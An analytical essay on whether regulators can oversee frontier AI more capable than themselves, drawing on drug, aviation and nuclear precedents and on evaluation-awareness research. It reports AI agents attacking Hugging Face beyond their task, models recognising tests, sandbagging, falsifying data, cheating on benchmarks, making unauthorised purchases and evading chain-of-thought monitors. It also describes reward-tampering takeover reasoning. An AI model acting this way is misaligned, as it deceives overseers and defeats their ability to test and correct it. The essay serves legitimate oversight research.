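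They knew this because they had built it only to win at chess. The developers of a frontier model are in a worse position because they reward good results in training without knowing exactly what aims the model will learn. A regulator who wants to rule out certain harms needs to know about those aims more than about the model's individual actions. Learning about them is also hard, but it is a different problem from matching the system's intelligence.

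In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow the order. So no AI can follow every possible order. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey that Yampolskiy co-wrote, notes that the proof would apply to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human. Soldiers can't follow every possible order either, but an army can still function.

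Yampolskiy has a better argument about discretion. If a passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!", a car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway, while a more sensible one pulls over where it is safe. At the far extreme, a car that knows what is good for its owner drives to the gym unasked. The more judgement the car exercises, the less the person controls it. He concludes that nobody can have both complete safety and complete control. He grants that a compromise could be very useful and carry only limited risk, but he considers limited risk unacceptable when the harm could be human extinction.

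Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, under which the best and simplest controller of a system must contain a model of that system. The theorem concerns the best possible controller, one that keeps the system exactly on course, so it does not show that every overseer must understand everything the AI does. A fuse contains no model of the appliance it protects, but it still cuts the power when the current gets too high. A licensing authority works more like a fuse, so it may be able to prevent a disaster without being able to steer the system.

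On the podcast, Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to avoid every fatal mistake, however much it changed or whoever attacked it. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake each day adds up to about 3.6% over a century, and with 1,000 such systems running independently, a fatal mistake is almost certain. This assumes that the daily risk never falls. In aviation it has fallen because investigators learned from crashes, but nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone. The case for a ban therefore depends on whether smaller failures would come first and whether people would respond to them, and no impossibility proof can establish either.

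### What people rely on when they cannot judge the work

Yampolskiy says that humans have never managed to make one another safe, since employees steal data and spouses cheat. He thinks society copes because people are roughly equal in intelligence and power, so a group can control an individual. Surgeons, central bankers and technical specialists are overseen by people who know less about their work, which suggests that the balance of power matters more than equal understanding.

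A patient who can't judge a surgeon's technique can still ask about results. If the surgeon has performed 300 similar operations without a death, the patient can be about 95% confident that the death rate is below 1%. In general, after n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. Voters judge results more roughly when they compare inflation with the central bank's target, as does a company's board when it asks whether a specialist's projects finished on time and worked.

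A track record is much less useful against rare catastrophes. To show in the same way that a disaster happens less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million uses without one. This is true of any dangerous technology, however simple. Deception adds another problem, because the rule assumes that the next case will be like the last. Unlike a surgeon who has operated well on 300 patients, an AI system might have a reason to behave well only until its overseers could no longer correct it. If so, a long record of good behaviour would not show how it would behave after that point.

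People also rely on rival experts. The patient asks another surgeon, legislators hear from economists who disagree with the central bank, and the board hires an outside firm to check its specialist's work. In each case the overseer is less capable than the expert but can consult another person who is at least as capable as the expert. When a system outperforms every human, overseers lose this option unless another AI system can take the rival's place.

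Whether a rival AI could help a less capable overseer depends on whether it would side with the overseer or with the system it reviews. Yampolskiy thinks copies of one model would readily protect one another, since each could regard the others as itself. In the Hugging Face attack, as far as investigators could tell, no agent tried to alert a human. Surgeons protect colleagues too, but they have separate careers and reputations, and some gain from exposing a rival's mistakes. A regulator would need evidence that an AI reviewer was similarly independent before relying heavily on its opinion.

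The last protection is dismissal. A patient can refuse an operation, a board can fire a specialist and politicians can replace a central bank governor. Rost gives the older example of the Roman Republic, which could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than his peers, who could punish him if he stayed on.

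A regulator can dismiss an AI system most easily before its release, when the developer holds the only copies and nobody depends on them. Yampolskiy objects that a system may already be dangerous during testing, and the July attack gives him some support, since it came from agents under test. After release, dismissal becomes harder even if the system is not superintelligent. Nobody can recall published weights, and a hospital or bank that has reorganised its work around a system may be unable to function without it.

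An overseer can therefore be much less capable than the system if failures are visible and survivable, an independent party can judge the work, and somebody can still turn the system off. A chess computer meets all these conditions even though it plays far better than its owner. A system that hid its aims could undermine each condition, and a more capable system would be better at hiding its aims. The third premise is strongest for systems that are both very capable and possibly deceptive.

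### Where the gap stood in late 2026

The fourth premise is that the gap is growing. Machines overtook the best humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, but those systems could do nothing else. General-purpose models have since moved into more demanding fields. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Very few regulators could have done the same. Mathematicians could still mark the answers, so the gap in solving the problems did not prevent people from judging the solutions.

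In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were better at finding holes in the company's network than its engineers were at closing them. After the attack on Hugging Face, however, outside investigators could reconstruct much of it within days, and people could understand the agents' methods even though they had been surprised by them.

The amount of material was a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of understanding it. Overseers could understand a single message without help, but both the investigators and Hugging Face relied on automated tools to get through the records.

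In other cases overseers could still tell that something was wrong. The internal tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 are evidence that a developer can catch a frontier model misbehaving, though nobody can count the failures they missed. Some AI systems have no advantage over people. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, did no better than untrained volunteers in research that Rost cites. Defendants could not examine it because its maker claimed trade secrets.

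Overseers may also be unable to tell whether a system is dangerous even when the gap in capability is small. By February 2026, for example, Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge no longer produced clear results. This could happen even if biologists knew at least as much as the model, because the tests measured the model's knowledge, while the danger depended on what somebody could do with its help.

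The trend supports the fourth premise, at least for software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, if agents can now complete tasks that take a person eight hours, in a year they will complete tasks that take about 26 hours. The overseer's work need not grow as fast, because checking a program may take much less time than writing it.

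## How other industries are regulated without full understanding

In 1887 the US Congress required railway fares to be "reasonable and just", and its members did not have to understand steam engines to do it. Jang uses this example in *We can't regulate AI* to answer people who think AI is too complex for politicians to regulate. The example seriously challenges the third premise, since states have long regulated things that officials could not have built or explained.

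Fares are easy to check, however, and regulating them did not prevent boiler explosions. To prevent those, Congress had passed a law in 1852 under which inspectors filled steamboat boilers with water at a higher pressure than they would carry in service. Inspectors could see whether a boiler held without knowing why boilers burst. This is a closer precedent for strict AI regulation than fare rules are, because the inspectors judged the product itself.

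Regulators often need little knowledge of their own because the companies they regulate have it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find that regulation usually assumes a firm knows the risks of its own activity and can control them, so the law can hold it responsible. They think autonomous agents weaken both assumptions. The user sets an agent's goal but the agent chooses the means, and knowledge of its faults is scattered among the developer, the companies that adapt it and the user. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face while the attack was happening. The most useful precedents are therefore those in which nobody fully understood the product, or in which the regulator could not simply trust the party it was inspecting.

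### Medicines

A company can sell a drug in the United States without knowing how it works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s and whose workings are still unclear. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classified 583 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2013 and 2023, and found the mechanism unclear for 49, or about 8%. Of the 424 drugs the European regulator approved, 12 had unclear mechanisms. If nobody knows how an older drug acts, a US labelling rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires the manufacturer to say so on the label.

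The FDA asks for a randomised trial rather than an explanation of how a drug works. Suppose 2,000 patients take part, and a computer picks 1,000 at random to receive the drug while the rest get an identical-looking placebo. Random assignment should make the two groups much alike in age, diet, genes and everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. If 150 patients die on the placebo and 100 on the drug, the drug is very probably the reason for the difference. A difference that large would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 such trials if the drug did nothing.

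The same trial is weak evidence about rare harms. By the rule of thumb used earlier for surgeons, even if none of the 1,000 patients on the drug suffers liver failure, there could be about 3,000 cases among a million users. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after approval, and can withdraw a drug if the reports are bad enough.

Knowing how a drug works still helps, especially when trials are scarce. A company may be able to shorten or skip the middle phase of testing if scientists understand the drug well. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, two senior officials announced in February 2026 that the FDA would normally require one main trial instead of two, and former officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the change. The company must also provide confirmatory evidence.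 *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) explains that this can be a second trial, data from similar drugs, or the science of how the drug works.

Some genetic diseases affect too few people for a randomised trial. The FDA's draft guidance on therapies tailored to such patients relies on a "plausible mechanism", according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). The developer must identify the specific abnormality, show a clear connection between it and the disease, and aim the therapy directly at the cause.

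Drug regulators ask for more understanding when they can do less testing. Nobody can directly test the worst risks from frontier models. Researchers could give a model to a randomly chosen half of a group of novices and measure how much better they do at laboratory work, but they cannot run a trial to see how often a system takes over the world. A drug regulator in that position would ask how the product works, which the developers of frontier models cannot yet explain.

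### Aircraft

Engineers understand aircraft well, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not employ enough of them to check every part of every design. It authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification on its behalf, and keeps the parts that seem new or risky for its own staff. This can work well as long as the FAA knows enough to choose the right parts to review itself and to notice when a delegate's answer is wrong.

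The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added a program called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The original design let MCAS move it by 0.6 degrees at a time, but after test flights Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the program act at low speeds too. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could act repeatedly if the sensor stayed wrong. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

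An international panel of aviation authorities, convened by the FAA, reported in October 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had also deceived the FAA's training-requirements staff about the change to MCAS. Staff with more expertise could still have been deceived, but they would have had a better chance of asking the right question.

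MCAS was a simple program that any competent aerospace engineer could have understood. The FAA had spent decades building the expertise it needed, but it still failed to catch the fault. A new AI regulator would start with less expertise and would probably have to delegate more of its work to companies that understand their own products less well than Boeing understood MCAS.

Aviation regulators eventually corrected the mistake. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation. Regulators could learn from the crashes because investigators had flight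 recorders to study and each crash was limited to one aircraft.

### Nuclear material

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) often deal with governments that may be lying and whose weapons scientists know more than they do. The inspectors can still do their job because they check physical material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5%, and weapons use about 90%. An instrument can measure this percentage in a sample, and the result doesn't depend on what the government says or how skilled its scientists are. Inspectors also count centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and wipe surfaces for traces of material that should not be there. Rost concludes that physical verification does not require inspectors to be as capable as the people they inspect.

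The basic method is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find only 540 kg, 10 kg is missing, and the IAEA assumes about 8 kg could be enough for a bomb.

Even nuclear material accounting has limits. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, or about ten bombs' worth. The accounting also covers only the material a country declares. The IAEA changed its methods after the discovery that Iraq had an undisclosed weapons programme and that Libya had secretly enriched uranium.

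Detecting a violation is also much easier than stopping it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and any member can leave on 90 days' notice. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the violations. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong but its power to correct violations as strained, because that power depends on a Security Council whose permanent members can block action.

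### Where frontier models differ

In all three industries, regulators can rely on the product not to behave differently just because it is being tested. People do behave differently in tests, so drug trials hide from patients and their doctors who is getting the placebo, but the drug's chemistry is the same in a trial as outside one. A government may try to deceive a nuclear inspector, but its uranium's isotopes do not change when the inspector measures them.

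Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers noticed the discrepancy by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them around. Regulators could then compare test results with ordinary use without waiting for a disaster. Frontier models can sometimes recognise tests too, but a regulator cannot safely find out whether a model would ever help start an epidemic by waiting to see what it does in ordinary use.

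Regulators in these industries can also usually learn from failures. AI regulators could learn a lot this way if developers have to report failures, because frontier models fail often and many of the failures, including the Hugging Face attack, are small enough to study. But some disasters may not happen on a small scale first, and lessons may become outdated. Metformin is the same molecule it was in the 1980s, so evidence about it has accumulated for decades. Developers replace frontier models too quickly for that, as Anthropic found with its longer studies of biological risk.

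Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of inspecting physical things, and doctors can count deaths and heart attacks. An AI inspector can count the chips used to train a model, but can't measure its abilities so directly. Tests can show that a model can do something, but if it fails, the testers may just not have asked in the right way. Rost therefore warns that a nuclear-style agency for AI could copy the IAEA's structure without the measurements that make the IAEA work.

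These differences do not affect every AI product equally. A program that reads X-rays has a narrow job, its mistakes appear one patient at a time, and doctors can compare its answers with later diagnoses. Regulators can treat it much like any other medical device, even if nobody can explain how it recognises a tumour. The precedents are inadequate mainly for general-purpose systems that may detect when they are being tested and whose worst failures would do too much harm for regulators to wait and learn from them.

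### Rost's comparison of six regimes

Rost looked for signs of this in five existing regimes that govern AI and, as an analogy, in nuclear inspection. He asked the same six questions about each. Three concern the legitimacy, accountability and non-domination discussed earlier. The other three are whether an outside body can correct or halt the system (corrigibility), whether the right level of government decides (subsidiarity), and whether the arrangement would survive the failure of one part (resilience). He rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing.

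| Regime | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| FDA rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
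| Nuclear inspection (analogy) | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Voluntary company commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The FDA does best, even though it has authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, most of them more sophisticated than sentencing software. It can order recalls and withdraw authorisation. The UK institute tests frontier models but cannot demand access to them or block their release, so Rost gives it a failing rating for corrigibility. Companies get a slightly better rating because they can correct their own systems.

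Rost also distinguishes six kinds of opacity, or reasons why overseers may be unable to see what they need to. Disclosure fully solves only proprietary opacity, which is ordinary commercial secrecy. For example, a statistician could assess COMPAS, the sentencing program, if a court ordered its makers to hand over the method. Disclosure helps partly when there is too much to review, or when standards bodies turn vague legal terms such as "fairness" into technical specifications. It does not help when there is nothing to count, as with a model's abilities.

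The two remaining kinds of opacity are the most troublesome. In adversarial opacity, the system detects an inspection and responds to it, so even full access to its weights may not reveal how it will behave elsewhere. In self-referential opacity, a company sets its own standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, so no independent overseer receives the information.

Rost places both adversarial opacity and company self-assessment at the far end of a scale of growing capability, but only adversarial opacity depends on what the system can do. A company could assess its own product even if the product were very simple. A law that gave an outside regulator access and the power to refuse a release would end self-assessment, however capable the model was, but it would not reduce adversarial opacity.

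The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. Rost devised the questions and did all the rating himself, and he accepts that another analyst could reasonably disagree, particularly on three borderline cases. It is also hard to separate the effect of capable systems from that of weak institutions, because the most capable models happen to come under voluntary promises, which would probably score badly whatever they governed. Excluding nuclear inspection, sentencing has three strained or failing ratings, the FDA one, the EU three, the UK institute four and the companies six. Without the companies there is hardly a trend, and Rost grants that ordering the regimes by the age of their institutions would fit the ratings about as well.

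He does offer a way to test the idea. If the trouble comes from systems that adapt to inspection, a very capable program that does not adapt, such as one that predicts protein shapes, should remain governable through disclosure. A less capable system that responds strategically should be harder to govern. Nobody has yet compared the two, but which is harder to govern is a better question than whether AI in general has become too capable to regulate.

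One of his findings is useful even if the trend is an illusion. Corrigibility and resilience seem to depend more on how well people design an institution than on how capable the system is, because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system, though it still needs some reason to do so.

### Approving changes in advance

Most of these precedents involve products that stay the same after approval. AI developers update their products constantly, and a full review of each update could take longer than the update stays in use. The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make when it first applies for approval. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

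The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the 2025 edition keeps. First, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will develop and test them, including the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

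One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. Suppose the original catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points. The manufacturer can then release a retrained version without another FDA review if tests show that it clearly reduces false alarms and catches at least 88% of emergencies.

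Suppose the retrained program can also predict instability before it begins. Nobody planned for this, and the agreed tests do not cover it. To offer prediction as a new function, the manufacturer must apply again, even though the program still does its original job as well as before. It must also apply again if it makes a planned change but departs from the agreed test method in a way that could significantly affect safety. In another example, the maker of ventilator software must apply again because it judged the results against a different reference standard.

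Rost considers this the most transferable design in his sample. A plan for a frontier model could set capability thresholds, test methods and the changes that would trigger an outside review. Company safety frameworks already contain something similar, but the company judges its own compliance and can rewrite the framework. Under a strict version, the regulator would have to approve the plan and any change to it. Requiring new approval for systems that keep changing would also take less work, since only changes outside the plan would need a full review.

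The method fits a medical device better than a general-purpose model. The monitor has one job, so its manufacturer can list most of what might change. Further training may improve a frontier model at hundreds of tasks at once, including some that nobody thought to test. A model that recognised the agreed tests could also pass them and behave differently afterwards. The monitor's manufacturer had good reason to report the unexpected ability because it wanted to advertise it, but a developer that discovered its model had become better at designing weapons would have an incentive not to report it.

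## What safety tests can show about a system that recognises them

Unlike a heart monitor, a frontier model may recognise that it is being tested. How much this reduces the test's value to a regulator depends on what the test was meant to prove.

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

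In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported the view of METR's Lawrence Chan that companies implicitly relied on models' low test scores to justify safety. A model that couldn't pass a biology quiz was unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. Once a model passes the quiz, the developer must argue instead that a model able to do harm will not do it. The evidence for that is usually a count of tests and failures.

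### What a clean record proves

If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases, the chance that it behaves well in 3,000 independent tests is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The rule for surgeons comes from solving the general equation (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of tests. This gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

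Now suppose the model recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 600 tests are informative, so the same clean record supports a bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, which is five times weaker. If the model recognises 99%, 30 tests are informative and the bound is about 10%. If it recognises all of them, the tests don't show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, and more tests of the same kind would not help. The tester usually doesn't know what share the model recognised, and 3,000 clean results look the same in every case.

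The tests also have to differ from one another, because three thousand slight variations on one scenario may reveal little more than the first few. METR (2026) estimates that finding the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, which fits the 3/n rule. Nearly all of those tasks would have to be free of faults. If design mistakes made 2% of them impossible, a perfect model would score 98%, and testers would wrongly conclude that no model was 99% reliable at any length.

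OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September 2026. In one test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, models were given very hard hacking problems and an opportunity to cheat by attacking something outside the task. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. Six days later the company added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety documentation for the model. The test used two services planted for the model to attack, so Astra's clean result is limited evidence about other situations and does not establish that it would respect every limit in real use.

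### The argument for banning what nobody can test

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, consider systems that testers could not fool. They conclude that developers should not be permitted to build the most capable "long-term planning agents".

A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. A program designed to maximise a company's profits over ten years would count, but one that plans only to the end of a chess game hardly would. The main example in current research is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method that uses rewards.

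Suppose a company gives such an agent one point for every day its customers are satisfied, and employees enter the points into a computer. The agent can earn points by satisfying customers, or by taking over the computer and awarding itself full points every day. The employees could stop this by correcting the points or switching the agent off, so an agent maximising its points would have a reason to prevent them from doing either. It could never completely rule out interference, but it could always use more resources to make interference a little less likely. Michael Cohen, the lead author, set out this reasoning on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024 and said such behaviour would likely lead to human extinction as a side effect.

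He listed the argument's assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at working out how the world functions, and it must gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its reward would benefit it, and the downside of experimenting with its own inputs must not be too large. Finally, there must be some course of action that would defeat human control.

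A regulator would want to know whether a particular agent would take such an opportunity. Testers could give it a real one, but if it succeeded, the test would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. They could instead give it a fake one in a sealed environment. If the agent recognises that the opportunity is fake, it has every reason to behave well, because only agents that pass will be released.

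The remaining option is to give the agent a fake opportunity convincing enough to fool it. Cohen accepts that this would work for a while. But he argues that years of successful studies on agents that could not recognise the tests would give a regulator no evidence about the first agent that could.

Cohen said some such agents would be "magnificent", but nobody knows how to make one that could defeat human control and reliably wouldn't. He and his colleagues therefore want strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents, and a database summary of their article lists mandatory reporting and production controls among its proposals. Cohen's ban is narrower than a ban on all advanced AI, because he would exempt systems that purely imitate people and relax the ban once somebody could verify that an advanced agent was safe. He has also designed an agent whose objective covers only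 what happens inside a sealed room until the door opens.

One objection is that developers do not train current models the way the argument assumes. Cohen largely agreed in 2024, calling language models reinforcement learners but "not very strong ones", since most of their ability came from imitating human text. The objection is weaker in late 2026, because OpenAI and others now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. It still has some force because training mostly rewards a model for finishing particular tasks, not for pursuing one goal over many years. A model may also pick up habits that earned reward in training without having reward as its goal. Cohen would reply that reinforcement learning exists to make agents maximise reward, and that better methods will come closer to doing so.

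"Sufficiently capable" is also hard to define. Cohen suggests listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape control and estimating the computation required to produce them. When asked for a figure, he said 10 to the power of twenty-something operations, or perhaps thirty-something, and those two estimates could differ by a factor of ten billion. A capability test would draw the line more precisely, but an agent above the line would have a reason to fail it. *Position* (2025) proposes instead to regulate agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own. An inspector could check a limit on these sequences in a finished product, but a user might get round it by restarting the agent whenever it stopped.

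Cohen concedes that any workable threshold would also cover safe systems. How much that matters depends on how soon models can reliably tell a test from real use. Researchers have started to measure this ability.

### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that includes the UK AI Security Institute, collects 746 records of AI conversations and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The researchers showed the records to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the exchange seemed to come from a genuine need or from somebody probing the model's behaviour.

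The reported score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for its small Haiku model to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's rose from 0.76 to 0.87 between two versions of Gemini.

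A regulator can't put a score of 0.89 straight into the calculation above, because it does not mean that the model recognises 89% of tests. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, which probably shows more awareness than a model would have unprompted, and they had to assume that the models answered honestly. All the models tended to find conversations written by Anthropic's Claude more realistic than others, and the identity of the model that wrote a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. But these models clearly do much better than guessing, and none of them is as new as Astra.

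Testers can also measure recognition by counting how often a model mentions it in its chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days of access to a near-final version of Astra. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, did so in 27.7% of samples at the first setting. These counts are a minimum, because a model can notice a test without writing that down.

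In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, it did so in none of 20,000 runs. Apollo said that with so much evaluation awareness and so little time, low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about Astra either way. It did not conclude that the failure rate under those instructions was below 0.015%, as the 3/n rule would suggest.

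Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they clearly ruled it out. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that nothing was real, the results would exaggerate the danger. However, mistaking a real environment for a test could itself be dangerous. In earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task.

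### How far overseers can rely on the chain of thought

If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, its written reasoning may reveal this. An experiment reported in METR (2026) shows how useful such reasoning can be to monitors. A METR researcher acted as an AI model and tried to get past existing monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the models of the time, whose notes monitors could read, would have found it very hard to get past them.

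According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile". When Astra came out, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model had more control over what it wrote there.

OpenAI measured that control by giving models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. In passages of about 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can follow such rules might also be able to tailor its reasoning to influence a monitor. OpenAI is still looking for the cause of the differences and says it is fairly confident that it did not directly reward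 or punish the content of the reasoning to any significant degree.

Much of the decline has a less worrying explanation, which is that Astra writes less. When it writes more, most of the gap closes, though not in every test. Writing less still leaves less to monitor, and Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. This weakens the case for treating a low score as evidence of safety, although nobody has shown that Astra would underperform on its own initiative. In one set of sabotage tests, however, a monitor caught almost everything when it had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning and OpenAI had set it to tolerate many false alarms. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated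 reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so harm that requires a lot of written reasoning should still be easier to detect.

OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol. But some of the evidence that Astra behaves better comes from monitors that read its chain of thought. They will raise fewer alarms if Astra writes down less incriminating reasoning, even if it behaves no better. That cannot explain the whole improvement, since Astra also did better in tests that measured outcomes. In simulated office work without extra instructions about asking for approval, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

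If later models get worse in the same way, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The company currently sets that limit itself. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* points out that some regulatory regimes also depend on being able to observe what a model does.

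### When the tests run out of hard tasks

A simpler problem is that tests of ability can become unreliable when a model is very capable. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR estimates it by running a model on a large set of tasks and fitting a curve to the results. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

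The reason is a shortage of long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. If a model completes all five, nobody can tell from the results whether its limit is 20 hours or 200. METR is working on harder tasks, but it times most of its tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them, which gets slower and more expensive as the tasks get longer. Meanwhile, METR (2026) finds that its results depend more and more on its choices of analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

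METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same set-up, so its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it counted the cheating. R&D World reports that the horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule. If METR leaves out the runs with cheating, the horizon is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

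If a law had required a licence for any model with a horizon above 100 hours, Sol would have needed one on the third count but not on the first. The regulator would have been arguing with OpenAI about how to classify cheating, and neither would have had a reliable number.

### Interpretability, monitoring in use and more realistic tests

Researchers can check whether a model recognises a test without asking it by using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. One tool is a probe, a simple statistical test that researchers fit to detect a particular pattern in the network's internal activity. Li and colleagues' survey of this research describes probes that detected evaluation awareness inside a large open-weight model from Meta. Another study found the same kind of signal in four families of open-weight models and found that it changed predictably with scale.

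Several groups, including Anthropic, have strengthened or weakened models' internal signs of evaluation awareness and found that this altered safety-relevant behaviour. In principle, a tester could run the 3,000 tests again with those signs suppressed. If the model then misbehaved more often, its earlier clean record would partly reflect its recognition of the tests. If its behaviour stayed the same, that would be reassuring, although the tester could not be sure that the intervention had suppressed every trace of awareness or that it had no other effects.

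This addresses Cohen's dilemma, because it could make a fake opportunity informative even when the agent is clever enough to see through it. But it is still mainly a research result. Outsiders cannot do it without access to the model's internal workings, which developers of closed models do not normally give. OpenAI still lists monitoring internal activity among the alternatives it is investigating. A regulator could reasonably demand such tests as extra evidence in 2026, but could not yet treat them as proof that a model is safe.

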